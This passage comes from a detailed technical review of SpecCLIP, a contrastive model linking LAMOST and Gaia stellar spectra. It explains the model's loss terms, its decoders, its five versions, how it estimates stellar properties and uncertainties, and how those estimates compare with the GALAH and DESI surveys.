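In a full batch, a factor of 1 would make the task impossible. Each GPU handles 1,024 pairs at a time, so each spectrum has at least 1,023 wrong partners. Even with the best possible similarities, 1 for the true match and −1 for all the others, the true match would get a probability of only 0.7 per cent.

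Other teams chose the factor differently. Radford and colleagues let training adjust it from a starting value of about 14 up to a limit of 100. Buck and Schwarz used the equivalent of 100, which worked best among the values they tried. They warn that their results depend on this choice. In the example, a factor of 100 would make the loss almost zero, and only stars with nearly identical spectra would still influence training. Zhao and colleagues took 15.5 from AstroCLIP and report no tests of other values.

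### What matching can discard

The contrastive loss depends only on how similar the embeddings are, so it does not reward the model for keeping information that only one telescope records. Because all embeddings have length 1, removing this information can even lower the loss. If it makes up a fifth of the squared length of each embedding, the similarity of a true pair cannot exceed 0.8, even when everything else agrees perfectly. The similarity can reach 1 if the projection networks drop that information.

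A star's velocity towards or away from Earth, for example, appears in LAMOST spectra as a small shift of all the lines. The finest detail in a Gaia XP spectrum corresponds to a shift of at least 3,000 kilometres per second, so ordinary stellar motions are practically invisible there. After plain matching, velocity estimates from LAMOST got worse, and their scatter rose from 5.3 to 6.8 kilometres per second. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two telescopes' different observing dates may be responsible. But Gaia's spectra are too coarse to show the velocity on any date, so a simpler explanation is that matching removed information found only in LAMOST spectra.

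Discarding private information from an embedding may also improve the estimates made from it, because that information includes random noise and detector faults, which differ between the two telescopes. Matching can also train the Gaia network to detect the slight differences between blurred spectra that correspond to real differences in the sharper ones.

Matching does not always remove information that only one kind of data shows clearly. *AstroCLIP*'s image embeddings remained about as good for classifying galaxy shapes as those of an earlier model trained only on images, although a spectrum does not show a galaxy's shape directly. This is only partly reassuring, because a spectrum does give indirect clues to shape. Spiral galaxies tend to have more young stars than elliptical ones.

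Kamai, Bronstein and Perets (2025) present a related model, DESA, in *Machine Learning Inference of Stellar Properties Using Integrated Photometric and Spectroscopic Data*. DESA combines LAMOST spectra with light curves from NASA's Kepler space telescope, but it does not use contrastive matching. A light curve records how a star's brightness changes over time, so it can reveal rotation or an orbiting companion. Kamai and colleagues argue that light curves and spectra describe such different aspects of a star that it makes little sense to force their embeddings to be alike.

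DESA instead uses a shared matrix, or table of numbers, to calculate one number from the star's light-curve features and one from its spectral features. Training brings these two numbers closer together but lets the features differ in other ways. A second part of the loss reduces the overlap in information between features.

In one test, Kamai and colleagues used a linear formula to estimate stars' colours and true brightness from the combined features. DESA reached an R² of 0.92, while four versions trained with standard alignment methods scored around zero. None of the four used CLIP's loss, so the test is weak evidence about SpecCLIP. Matching is also easier to justify in SpecCLIP, because both telescopes record spectra and Gaia's range includes all the LAMOST wavelengths that the model uses.

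Another of their objections does apply to SpecCLIP. Contrastive training treats every other star in the batch as equally wrong, although stars vary continuously and two of them can be nearly identical. In the worked example, the star with a similarity of 0.60 may have nearly the same temperature and composition, but the loss still pushes it away. Repeat observations cause a similar problem, because two spectra of the same star count as different stars if they are in the same batch. Such repeats should be rare in SpecCLIP, where each batch is a tiny sample of the training set, but nearly identical stars are probably common.

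### Four decoders to keep more information

To protect private information, Zhao and colleagues add decoders, networks that turn an embedding back into a spectrum. Two of them rebuild the spectrum that the embedding came from, one for LAMOST and one for Gaia. Two more predict the other telescope's spectrum. The total loss is

L_total = L_clip + w_recon × L_recon + w_pred × L_pred

where L_recon is the error of the rebuilt spectra, L_pred is the error of the predicted ones, and the two weights *w* control how much each error counts.

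A decoder can rebuild a LAMOST spectrum accurately only if the embedding keeps details that Gaia cannot record, including the small shifts that reveal velocity. Predicting the Gaia spectrum requires only the information that both telescopes record. Prediction can make this shared information more detailed, and it provides the translation between spectra that the press reports emphasised, but it does little to preserve information that only one telescope records.

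Predicting one telescope's spectrum of a star from another's is the kind of task that CLIP's developers abandoned as inefficient. It is easier for stars than for photos because a photo can have many equally good captions, while a normal star's spectrum from one telescope largely determines what another would record, apart from noise and dust.

Each LAMOST decoder has 25.8 million parameters and each Gaia decoder has 8.5 million. Together, the four decoders have more parameters than either encoder, but they are not needed to estimate temperatures or abundances after training.

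The LAMOST decoders do not reproduce the full strength of the lines, because their target is the rescaled spectrum, in which weak and strong lines look similar in size. The overall depth of the lines helps to identify iron-poor stars, but reconstruction therefore does little directly to preserve it in the embedding. The information may still survive because the encoder receives the standard deviation separately. Matching may also preserve part of it, because iron affects Gaia's colours too.

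### Why better reconstruction preserves information

Zhao and colleagues justify the rebuilding decoders with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a spectrum *x* and its embedding *z*, it is

I(x; z) = H(x) − H(x|z)

H(x) is the uncertainty about the spectrum before seeing the embedding, and H(x|z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose there are only eight possible spectra, all equally likely. Identifying one takes three yes-or-no questions, or 3 bits. If the embedding narrows the choice to two, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is 2 bits.

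The aim is to make I(x; z) large. H(x) depends only on the stars and the telescope, so training can't change it. That leaves H(x|z), which should be as small as possible:

H(x|z) = −E[log p(x|z)]

Here p(x|z) is the true probability of each spectrum given the embedding, and E means the average over all stars. Because p(x|z) is unknown, the decoder supplies a substitute, q(x|z), which assigns high probability to spectra close to the decoder's output and low probability to others.

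Using the wrong probabilities can never lower the average. A fair coin, for example, has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Someone who believes it lands heads 90 per cent of the time would calculate −½ log₂(0.9) − ½ log₂(0.1), which is about 1.74 bits. In the same way,

H(x|z) ≤ −E[log q(x|z)]

and putting this into the first formula gives

I(x; z) ≥ H(x) + E[log q(x|z)]

The right-hand side is a lower bound, a value that the mutual information cannot fall below.

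The last step is to choose a shape for *q*. If the probability at each wavelength falls off exponentially with the distance from the decoder's output x̂, a shape known as a Laplace distribution, then

−log q(x|z) = ‖x − x̂‖₁ / b + constant

The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences over all wavelengths, and *b* is a fixed width. A smaller reconstruction error therefore makes log q larger, which raises the lower bound on the mutual information.

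If *q* is a bell curve instead, the same steps lead to squared errors, which are more sensitive to the faulty values in LAMOST spectra. Suppose a rebuilt spectrum is off by 0.05 at 1,461 of its 1,462 points, and by 10 at the last because of a detector fault. The faulty point accounts for about 12 per cent of the total absolute error but more than 96 per cent of the total squared error. Zhao and colleagues use absolute errors for this reason and because squared errors tend to smooth out narrow lines.

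The argument has two limits. First, training can raise the lower bound by improving only the decoder, without changing what the embedding contains. Second, the mutual information is between the embedding and the recorded spectrum, including its noise, rather than the star itself. An embedding that reproduces every random fluctuation would have high mutual information without being any better for measuring iron.

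*AstroCLIP* justifies the contrastive loss in a similar way. Lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the two embeddings, rather than between an embedding and its own spectrum. This bound cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size. For 1,024 pairs, the limit is 10 bits, just enough to identify one star among 1,024. Larger batches allow finer distinctions because they are more likely to contain nearly identical stars. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, and Buck and Schwarz used 16,384.

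### The five versions of SpecCLIP

Zhao and colleagues trained five versions to see what each part contributes. The letter *r* stands for reconstruction and *p* for prediction.

| Version | Matches pairs | Rebuilds each spectrum | Predicts the other telescope's spectrum | Separate private part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | yes | no | no | no |
| CLIP-r | yes | yes | no | unclear |
| CLIP-p | yes | no | yes | no |
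| CLIP-pr | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CLIP-split | yes | yes | yes | yes |

CLIP-pr uses the same 768 numbers for matching, rebuilding and predicting. CLIP-split instead has two projection networks for each telescope. One produces a shared part of 512 numbers, which the program uses for matching and for predicting the other telescope's spectrum. The other produces a private part, which the program leaves out of matching. The rebuilding decoders receive both parts, so the private part can hold details such as velocity without lowering the similarity between two spectra of the same star.

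The SpecCLIP paper gives two different lengths for the private part, 128 numbers in the main text and 256 in the appendix. Zhao and colleagues' later paper on applying the model to DESI also gives 256. The length of 256 is almost certainly correct, since 512 and 256 add up to 768, the embedding length they list for the released version of CLIP-split.

The shared and private parts are not strictly separated. The loss does not penalize storing the same information in both, so the private part may repeat some of what is in the shared part. The shared part can also hold some private information if this helps reconstruction more than it harms matching.

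The paper also describes CLIP-r inconsistently. The list of versions presents it as plain CLIP with reconstruction decoders added, but the section on the loss describes reconstruction from shared and private parts produced by separate projection networks, as in CLIP-split. If the second description is correct, CLIP-r differs from CLIP in two ways, so comparing them shows less about the effect of the decoders alone. On stellar properties, the four versions with decoders differ only slightly from plain CLIP in most cases, with velocity as the main exception.

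Zhao and colleagues set both loss weights to 1 without tuning them. The three parts of the loss are on different scales, so equal weights do not give them equal influence. As written, the formula for the reconstruction error adds up 1,462 differences for each LAMOST spectrum, so an average error of 0.1 per point contributes about 146. By comparison, the contrastive loss for random guessing among 1,024 candidates is 6.9. If the program averages over the points instead, the same reconstruction error contributes 0.1. Reconstruction could therefore dominate training or barely affect it, depending on whether the program sums or averages the differences.

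A higher reconstruction weight would preserve more private information, but also more noise. The best weight probably differs between tasks, because velocity depends on details that only LAMOST records, while other properties may benefit from a cleaner shared embedding. Zhao and colleagues suggest tuning the weights in future work, but caution that optimising them for particular tasks could make the model less useful for others.

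## Estimating temperature, chemical composition and age

Zhao and colleagues estimate a star's properties from its embedding with a much smaller network, trained on stars whose properties astronomers have already measured by other methods.

### One small network for each property

The usual choice is a multilayer perceptron (MLP). It calculates 1,024 numbers from the embedding's 768, then 512, then 64 and finally a single one, such as [Fe/H]. Each new number is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the previous layer, plus a constant, and the network replaces negative results with zero in every layer but the last. Otherwise, the layers would amount to one weighted sum and could learn only straight-line relationships. Training adjusts about 1.4 million weights to reduce the average squared difference between the output and the label.

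The phrase "in one go" in the Chinese Academy of Sciences report applies only to the shared embedding, because each property has its own MLP. These separate networks can also give inconsistent estimates for a star, such as a temperature and a gravity that no real star has together. An MLP takes about a millisecond per spectrum on one graphics processor, so estimating one property for all 13.5 million LAMOST spectra would take less than four hours.

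Zhao and colleagues describe this as "few-shot" learning, a term that normally refers to a handful of examples, or at most a few hundred. They train most of their networks on about 100,000 labelled stars, roughly one for every ten spectra used in pre-training. A real test of few-shot learning would compare embeddings with raw spectra at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labels. They report only that more labels help and that the improvement may not have levelled off at 100,000.

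For each property, training uses 81 per cent of the labelled stars, validation uses 9 per cent, and testing uses the remaining 10 per cent, usually about 10,000 stars. Training stops once the validation results have not improved for ten passes.

### Where the labels come from

| Property (from LAMOST spectra) | Labelled stars | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | about 100,000 | LAMOST's own catalogue |
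| Surface gravity | 100,000 | Kepler where available, otherwise APOGEE |
| Iron, [Fe/H] | 100,118 | APOGEE above −2, collections of iron-poor stars below |
| Twelve other abundance ratios | 85,400 | APOGEE |
| Radial velocity | 100,299 | APOGEE |
| Reddening by dust | 86,000 | Pairs of similar stars, using LAMOST's catalogue |
| Mass, radius, age and two vibration frequencies | 3,029 | Kepler |
| Spacing of core vibrations | 4,034 | Kepler, red giants only |

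The temperature labels come from LASP, LAMOST's official pipeline, so the network learns to reproduce LASP's temperature scale. If LASP overestimates the temperature of some kind of star by 100 kelvin, SpecCLIP will too, and the test cannot reveal the error because its labels contain it. LASP also works from LAMOST spectra, usually the same one the network receives, so noise in the spectrum can affect the label and the estimate in the same way. The R² of 0.99 for temperature from LAMOST is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. The R² of 0.974 for temperature from Gaia is more informative because those estimates, although tested against the same labels, come from a separate observation.

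Most other labels come from higher-resolution spectra. APOGEE, an infrared survey, supplies the iron labels down to [Fe/H] = −2. Below that, the team uses two compilations of published measurements (PASTEL and SAGA), stars that LAMOST found and Japan's Subaru telescope re-observed, and a collection of ultra metal-poor stars. These sources use different spectral lines and methods, so the iron scale may have a small step near −2, which the network would learn as if it were real.

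The mass and age labels come from vibrations. Sound waves inside a star make its brightness flicker slightly, and NASA's Kepler telescope recorded this flicker for thousands of stars. Two numbers summarise it: ν_max, the frequency at which the vibrations are strongest, and Δν, the spacing between successive overtones. Δν depends on the star's average density, and ν_max mainly on its surface gravity. Together with the temperature *T*, they give the mass *M*. In the simplest version, with every quantity in units of the Sun's value,

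M = ν_max³ × Δν⁻⁴ × T^1.5

A 1 per cent error in Δν therefore changes the estimated mass by 4 per cent. A giant's age then follows from its mass, because heavier stars use up their hydrogen sooner.

A spectrum contains clues to a star's mass, although it does not show these vibrations. When a star becomes a giant, churning gas brings up nitrogen-rich material from the interior, in an amount that depends on the star's mass. Molecules containing carbon or nitrogen absorb light at wavelengths LAMOST observes. A network could also estimate age from composition alone, since stars with a high ratio of alpha elements to iron are usually old, but it would then be wrong about the few that are young.

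Oxygen raises a similar problem, because its estimates reach an R² of about 0.73 even though the window from 400 to 560 nm contains no strong oxygen line. Some of the information is physical, since oxygen in a cool star binds carbon and weakens the bands of carbon molecules. The rest probably comes from the correlation between oxygen and magnesium across stars. If a star departs from that correlation, its oxygen estimate could be wrong with no sign of the error.

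Each reddening label is the difference in colour between a dusty star and a nearly dust-free one of the same temperature, gravity and iron content. The comparison relies on LAMOST's catalogue, so errors in LASP's temperatures affect these labels as well.

Zhao and colleagues sampled the labelled stars so that ordinary ones would not dominate. For temperature, they divided stars by temperature and gravity into a grid of 100 by 100 cells and took at most four from each cell. That gives at most 40,000 stars, but the paper reports about 100,000, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. For velocity, they took up to 1,600 stars from each of 800 bins between −800 and 800 kilometres per second. They call the result roughly uniform, but an even spread would put only about 125 stars in each bin, so a cap of 1,600 trims only the most crowded bins. Stars faster than 500 kilometres per second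 are also very rare in the Milky Way.

### Estimating a range instead of a single value

An MLP gives a single value without an uncertainty. For some properties, the team also uses simulation-based inference (SBI), which gives a probability distribution over the possible values. SBI is named for problems where scientists simulate the training examples, but here the team trains it on real spectra with labels.

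The network learns a function q(y|z), the probability of a property *y* given an embedding *z*, and training raises the probability that it assigns to the correct labels. One of the two designs is the masked autoregressive flow (MAF). For a single property, each of its steps has the form

y = μ(z) + s(z) × u

where *u* is a random number from a standard bell curve, and the network calculates the centre μ and the width *s* from the embedding. The team applies two steps in a row, but shifting and stretching a bell curve twice still produces a bell curve. The other design, the neural spline flow (NSF), replaces the straight-line stretch with a flexible rising curve, so its probabilities can be lopsided or have two peaks.

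SBI usually has a smaller typical scatter σ than the MLP, while the MLP often has an equal or higher R². Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to their use of the median of the SBI distribution, which is less sensitive to outliers than the mean. But a bell curve's median and mean are the same, so for MAF the difference must come from training. Apart from a constant, its penalty for one star is

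log s + (y − μ)² / (2s²)

If the estimate for a noisy spectrum is off by 0.5 dex, the penalty is about 10.2 with a curve of width 0.1, but only −0.2 with a width of 0.5. The network can therefore widen the curve for difficult stars instead of shifting its centre. An MLP trained on squared errors cannot do this, so a few bad spectra can distort its estimates for all the others.

Neither design is best in every case. NSF had the lowest scatter for temperature but did poorly on stars with [Fe/H] below about −2 and underestimated high velocities. Both problems disappeared when the team switched to MAF. SBI is also about five times slower than an MLP.

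### Testing whether the uncertainties are right

A stated uncertainty is useful only if it matches how often the estimates are wrong. To test this, the team takes 200 stars, draws many values from each star's distribution, and counts how many fall below the correct label, which gives the label's rank. If the distributions are right, every rank is equally likely, so the label falls among the lowest tenth of the drawn values for about a tenth of the stars. Distributions that are too narrow produce too many very low and very high ranks, while those that are too wide produce too many middle ranks.

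A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the ranks with an even spread. It finds the largest gap between the observed and expected shares of stars below any rank and calculates a *p*-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. The team accepts a model if *p* is above 0.05, which for 200 stars allows a gap of nearly ten percentage points. A model whose real errors are 30 per cent larger than its estimated errors would still pass more than half the time.

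Some models still fail. The team tried MAF on seven kinds of input to estimate temperature from Gaia spectra: raw spectra, pre-trained embeddings and the five aligned versions. Only plain CLIP produced a result; all five training runs failed for each of the other six inputs. A bell curve may be the wrong shape here, because a hot star behind dust can resemble a cooler one without dust. The more flexible NSF passed for all seven inputs.

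The team also trained one SBI model to estimate all twelve abundance ratios together from the pre-trained LAMOST embeddings. Joint estimates can show trade-offs between elements that separate estimates cannot. For example, carbon and nitrogen both affect the bands of the molecule CN, so the same spectrum may fit either more carbon and less nitrogen or the reverse.

In this joint model, the distributions for titanium and calcium failed the rank test. Even if every distribution were correct, two or more of twelve independent tests would fail about 12 per cent of the time, so the failures are not strong evidence of a fault. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the model needs more tuning before its joint estimates are reliable.

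The paper also reports SBI results differently from MLP results. Each MLP figure is an average over five training runs, while each SBI figure comes from the run with the lowest scatter among those that passed the rank test. This favours SBI because the best of five similar runs will look better than the average by luck alone, and because a model with only a 20 per cent chance of passing on each run has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once in five. The two kinds of figures are therefore not closely comparable.

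### What the embeddings add

Each cell in this table gives σ, then R², for the test stars. All rows use MLPs except age, which uses SBI. The last column gives the range over the five aligned versions.

| | Raw spectrum | Pre-trained embedding | Aligned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From LAMOST** | | | |
| Iron, [Fe/H] (dex) | 0.070 / −0.882 | 0.066 / 0.939 | 0.056–0.058 / 0.949–0.954 |
| Surface gravity (dex) | 0.101 / 0.958 | 0.091 / 0.981 | 0.079–0.086 / 0.982–0.985 |
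| Alpha elements, [α/Fe] (dex) | 0.023 / 0.872 | 0.021 / 0.906 | 0.020 / 0.91–0.92 |
| Chromium, [Cr/Fe] (dex) | 0.081 / 0.177 | 0.076 / 0.225 | 0.074–0.075 / about 0.24 |
| Age (billion years) | 1.57 / 0.655 | 1.49 / 0.684 | 1.34–1.40 / 0.72–0.75 |
| Reddening (magnitudes) | 0.075 / −36.886 | 0.076 / 0.711 | 0.069–0.072 / about 0.74 |
| **From Gaia** | | | |
| Iron, [Fe/H] (dex) | 0.469 / −0.389 | 0.126 / 0.884 | 0.111–0.113 / about 0.90 |
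| Surface gravity (dex) | 0.757 / 0.580 | 0.206 / 0.953 | 0.171–0.175 / about 0.96 |
| Alpha elements, [α/Fe] (dex) | 0.103 / −0.047 | 0.056 / 0.737 | 0.048–0.050 / 0.76–0.78 |
| Reddening (magnitudes) | 0.077 / 0.725 | 0.036 / 0.921 | 0.035–0.036 / about 0.93 |

Alignment modestly improves on pre-training for every property in the table. For iron, it lowers the scatter by 12 to 15 per cent for estimates from LAMOST spectra and by 10 to 12 per cent for those from Gaia. The typical error in the amount of iron itself falls from about 16 to 14 per cent with LAMOST and from about 34 to 29 per cent with Gaia. The Gaia result matters more in practice because Gaia has spectra of far more stars.

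The improvement also held when the team aligned LAMOST with the Gaia transformer instead of the autoencoder, with a scatter of 0.057 to 0.059 dex in iron estimates from LAMOST. Some of the improvement may still come from the extra projection networks rather than from the second telescope.

The estimates for chromium have a scatter of only 0.075 dex, but their R² of 0.24 means that they explain only about a quarter of the variation between stars. Guessing the average for every star would do nearly as well. The scatter is small largely because chromium and iron form in much the same explosions, so their ratio barely varies. Errors in the APOGEE labels may account for much of the variation that remains. Nickel has an even smaller scatter of 0.025 dex and an R² of only about 0.49.

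The vibration data come closest to a few-shot test, with 3,029 labelled stars and only about 300 in the test set. Aligned embeddings improve estimates of mass and age, but not of the two vibration frequencies. For ν_max, the raw spectra give a scatter of 20.5 microhertz, compared with 22.1 to 23.8 for the embeddings. This difference is small enough to be chance, but it is the opposite of what alignment should produce. The R² for ν_max ranges from 0.17 to 0.68 depending on the input, probably because about 30 of the test stars are compact stars that vibrate at far higher frequencies than giants, so a few errors among them dominate the result. Zhao and colleagues see no clear winner in this group and suggest that the sample is too small.

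### How weak baselines exaggerate the gains

Zhao sums up these results in the seminar slides as "Raw spectra < Embeddings". The table supports this, but some of the raw-spectrum results are so poor that they reflect the limits of the small network more than those of the spectra.

Surface gravity estimated from Gaia spectra is the clearest case. The MLP on raw spectra has a scatter of 0.757 dex, a typical error of nearly a factor of six. SBI on the same spectra has a scatter of 0.202 dex, with a network about a ninth the size, so the raw spectra contain information about gravity that the MLP failed to extract. Replacing raw spectra with aligned embeddings reduces the scatter by about 77 per cent with MLPs and about 18 per cent with SBI, which reaches 0.164 to 0.167 dex.

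With NSF, temperature estimates from raw Gaia spectra have a scatter of 137 kelvin, compared with 150 for the pre-trained embeddings and 130 to 133 for the aligned ones. For LAMOST, raw spectra with NSF have the lowest scatter of any combination, 77 kelvin, compared with 82 to 85 for the aligned embeddings. But the embeddings have a higher R², 0.99 against 0.982, so their squared errors are a little over half as large. Their main benefit for LAMOST temperatures seems to be fewer large errors rather than greater precision on a typical star.

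The largest gain in the table, from 0.469 to 0.126 dex for Gaia iron, has no SBI result on raw spectra to compare it with. Judging by the gravity results, a better baseline would probably shrink the gain considerably. Scaling is one likely cause of the MLP's poor results. Flux values in Gaia spectra vary greatly between wavelengths and between stars, and the team used the same training settings for every input. The SBI software normally rescales its inputs automatically.

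The negative R² values for LAMOST have a different cause. Suppose 10,000 test stars have a natural spread of 0.7 dex in iron abundance. If every estimate were off by 0.07 dex, the squared errors would total 49 and R² would be 0.99. For R² to be −0.882, they would have to total about 9,200, which a single estimate wrong by 96 dex would produce. No real star could have an iron abundance that extreme, so limiting the output to the range of the labels would remove most of the problem.

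A raw LAMOST spectrum can lead to such an estimate when the fitted continuum is close to zero, because dividing by it gives very large values. The encoder avoids this by rescaling each spectrum to a standard deviation of 1, so no value in a 1,462-point spectrum can exceed about 38. This rescaling may explain part of the embeddings' advantage in R².

Two further results suggest that a few stars are responsible. The paper lists the raw LAMOST baseline for reddening twice, with almost identical scatter but an R² of −36.9 in one place and −23.2 in the other. In a later paper, Zhao and colleagues reused the raw-spectrum network for iron on 5,539 stars from the DESI survey. Without further training, it reached an R² of 0.873, compared with 0.833 to 0.851 for networks that used SpecCLIP embeddings, so it must have learned something useful about iron.

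### Why alignment makes velocities worse

Alignment mainly harms estimates of radial velocity, a star's speed towards or away from Earth. The table gives the scatter in kilometres per second for LAMOST spectra.

| Input | MLP | SBI (MAF) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw spectrum | 6.07 | 4.57 |
| Pre-trained | 5.35 | 4.65 |
| CLIP (matching only) | 6.78 | 5.77 |
| CLIP-p (adds prediction) | 6.75 | 5.79 |
| CLIP-r (adds reconstruction) | 6.16 | 5.24 |
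| CLIP-pr (adds both) | 6.24 | 5.27 |
| CLIP-split (adds both and a private part) | 5.29 | 4.58 |

Velocity estimates depend on tiny shifts in the spectral lines. A velocity of 5.3 kilometres per second moves the lines by about a thirteenth of the spacing between neighbouring flux points. Matching tends to remove these shifts from the embedding because Gaia's XP spectra are too coarse to show them.

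The results for the decoders fit this explanation. Predicting the Gaia spectrum makes almost no difference, while rebuilding the LAMOST spectrum recovers a little under half of the loss. CLIP-split recovers all of the loss because its private part can store the line shifts, and the small network that estimates velocity receives both parts.

The explanation that Zhao and colleagues offer, different observing dates, fits less well, because most stars' velocities stay nearly constant over a few years.

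The paper describes the design of CLIP-r in two conflicting ways, and the velocity estimates suggest which is right. If CLIP-r had a separate private part, its velocity estimates should have recovered as fully as those of CLIP-split. They are instead close to those of CLIP-pr, so CLIP-r, like CLIP-pr, probably uses a single embedding.

### Choosing between the five versions

Zhao and colleagues compare the versions by counting how often each has the best σ or R² among the MLP results. CLIP-pr leads with 29 of a possible 48, followed by CLIP-r with 24, CLIP with 19, CLIP-split with about 18 and CLIP-p with 15. Raw spectra and pre-trained embeddings have none. Versions with decoders that reconstruct spectra do better than their counterparts without them, which supports adding the decoders.

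However, the count exaggerates the differences. Many results are ties, so the five totals add up to more than twice 48. For example, all five versions have a scatter of 0.020 dex for the alpha elements from LAMOST, so each gets a point. A lead of 0.001 also counts as much as a lead of 15 per cent, and the paper does not show how much the results vary between training runs. Zhao and colleagues call the gains from reconstruction modest and dependent on the task.

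With LAMOST spectra, CLIP-split has the lowest scatter for iron, gravity and velocity, and its velocity scatter is 15 per cent below that of CLIP-pr. With Gaia spectra, the choice of version hardly matters, because the five versions are within about 4 per cent of one another on every property.

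## Checking the estimates against other surveys

The scores so far come from stars that the SpecCLIP team held out from its own labelled data. As with LASP's temperatures, such tests cannot reveal errors in the labels. The test stars also have the same mix of types as the training stars, so a good score may not carry over to a sample with a different mix.

Comparing the estimates with another survey's measurements is a harder test. The main reference is GALAH, an Australian survey. *The GALAH Survey* (Buder, Kos and colleagues, 2024) describes its fourth data release. The SpecCLIP team used none of GALAH's measurements for training. GALAH observes visible light at a resolving power of 28,000, while APOGEE observes infrared light, so the two surveys mostly measure different spectral lines. Both still depend on theoretical models of stellar atmospheres, so an error in those models could affect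 both in the same way.

### Velocity and iron from LAMOST spectra

Zhao and colleagues made three comparisons with LAMOST spectra as input. In each, they also tested the values in LAMOST's official catalogue.

| Property | Reference | Stars | Main cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radial velocity | GALAH | 49,905 | Signal-to-noise ratio of at least 20 in both surveys, successful GALAH velocity fit |
| Iron, [Fe/H] | GALAH | 33,411 | Signal-to-noise ratio of at least 30 in both surveys, no GALAH warning about iron, at least 4,000 kelvin |
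| Iron, [Fe/H] | DESI | 119,335 | Signal-to-noise ratio of at least 30 in both surveys, successful DESI fit, [Fe/H] of at least −3.8 |

The official pipeline's velocities scatter around GALAH's by 4.22 kilometres per second, compared with 4.51 for the pre-trained LAMOST encoder and 4.53 for CLIP-split. With almost 50,000 stars, chance would change these figures by only about 0.01 or 0.02, so the official pipeline's lead of about 7 per cent is real. GALAH's own errors add little to the scatter, because its velocities are typically accurate to about 0.1 kilometres per second.

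SpecCLIP does better on bias, the average difference from the reference. Zhao and colleagues describe its bias as significantly smaller than the official pipeline's. This makes the velocities more accurate as they stand, but a constant bias is easy to remove. Suppose one method gives velocities that are 5 kilometres per second too low on average, with a scatter of 4.22, and another is only 0.5 too low, with a scatter of 4.53. Their typical total errors are

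√(5² + 4.22²) = 6.5 and √(0.5² + 4.53²) = 4.6

Adding 5 to every velocity from the first method reduces its error to 4.2, making that method the better of the two. SpecCLIP's networks learn such a correction because their velocity labels come from APOGEE. A user of the official catalogue can make the same correction using a few hundred stars that both surveys have observed.

For iron, CLIP-split has lower scatter and lower bias than the official pipeline when GALAH is the reference. This is the clearest evidence that SpecCLIP improves on LAMOST's catalogue for ordinary stars. The comparison barely tests very iron-poor stars, because most GALAH stars belong to the Milky Way's disc and have [Fe/H] above −1.

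The team also checked whether a star's motion affects its iron estimate. They used the model's own velocity estimates to shift each spectrum's lines to where they would be if the star were at rest, then estimated iron again. The results were about the same, so users can skip this step for most stars. This may not apply to fast stars, because the GALAH sample contains few of them. A typical disc star moves at a few tens of kilometres per second relative to Earth, which shifts its LAMOST spectrum by less than one flux point. A star from the outer Milky Way moving at 300 kilometres per second has its spectrum shifted by more than four points.

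### How the plateau at −2.5 disappears

The comparison with DESI includes many more iron-poor stars. When the official LAMOST values are plotted against DESI's, the points follow the diagonal down to about −2.5 and then level off because of the gap in LASP's ELODIE library. With SpecCLIP, the points continue down the diagonal, and the iron-poor stars show less scatter.

Huang presents this as the elimination of the "plateau bias" in *Synergy between SPHEREx and LAMOST*, the slides of a talk on combining LAMOST with a NASA infrared satellite. Yet SpecCLIP's overall scatter against DESI is about the same as the official pipeline's. One reason is that very iron-poor stars are rare. If 1,000 of the 119,335 stars were on the plateau, with values 0.6 dex too high on average, they would change the overall bias by only 0.005 dex. They would hardly affect the scatter either, because the team discards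 the largest errors before calculating it.

Errors in DESI's catalogue can also hide a difference between the two methods. If the errors of a method and its reference are independent, the observed scatter is

σ_observed = √(σ_method² + σ_reference²)

If the reference values have an error of 0.15 dex, a method with an error of 0.06 dex shows a scatter of 0.162 dex against them, and a method with an error of 0.09 dex shows a scatter of 0.175 dex. The second method's error is 50 per cent larger, but its scatter is only 8 per cent larger.

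DESI's spectra have a resolving power of about 2,000 to 3,200 in blue light, which makes them only slightly sharper than LAMOST's. In their later paper on DESI, Zhao and colleagues note that the survey's original iron values have biases that vary with temperature, and that the trends differ between dwarfs and giants. They correct for these trends in one of that paper's checks, but the SpecCLIP paper mentions no such correction. DESI can therefore reveal an error as large as the plateau, but it is unreliable for measuring differences of a few hundredths of a dex.

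The improvement below −2.5 probably comes more from the labels than from matching LAMOST with Gaia. The pre-trained LAMOST encoder, which was never matched with Gaia, also removes the plateau. Both versions use the same set of very iron-poor labelled stars. A simple network trained on raw LAMOST spectra with the same labels might remove the plateau too, but the comparison does not include one.

### Iron from Gaia spectra

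To check iron estimates from Gaia XP spectra, the team used GALAH again and added a 2024 catalogue by Viswanathan and colleagues, which gives iron abundances from the finer near-infrared spectra of Gaia's Radial Velocity Spectrometer (RVS). Zhao and colleagues report a scatter below 0.08 dex (an error of about 20 per cent in the amount of iron) for stars with [Fe/H] above −2, and below 0.18 dex (about 50 per cent) for stars with less iron. Estimates made after matching with LAMOST had less scatter and bias than those from the pre-trained Gaia encoder.

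The RVS catalogue is a partly indirect check on iron. The strongest lines in its wavelength range are the three calcium lines between 850 and 866 nm, and in very iron-poor stars little else is visible. Iron abundances from these stars' spectra therefore depend partly on how much calcium such stars usually have.

The 0.08 dex is also lower than the 0.11 dex from the team's held-out test, probably mainly because the stars are different. The team balanced its labelled set to include many iron-poor stars, which are harder to measure because their lines are weak. The GALAH stars are mostly fairly bright disc stars with plenty of iron, so their XP spectra have less noise and stronger features.

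The two figures also come from different calculations. For the outside comparisons, the team used 3σ clipping, which discards every error larger than three times the standard deviation, recalculates the standard deviation and repeats. The held-out scores use a method that gives large errors less weight. If four fifths of the errors had a typical size of 0.06 dex and the rest 0.25 dex, the ordinary standard deviation would be 0.12 dex, the held-out method would give about 0.08, and repeated clipping about 0.07. So clipping lowers the figure somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference.

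A smaller difference is that the networks used for the iron comparisons had slightly more training data. The team trained them on the training and validation stars together, then used the test stars to decide when to stop training. Those test stars are therefore unsuitable for judging the retrained networks, but GALAH is still an outside reference.

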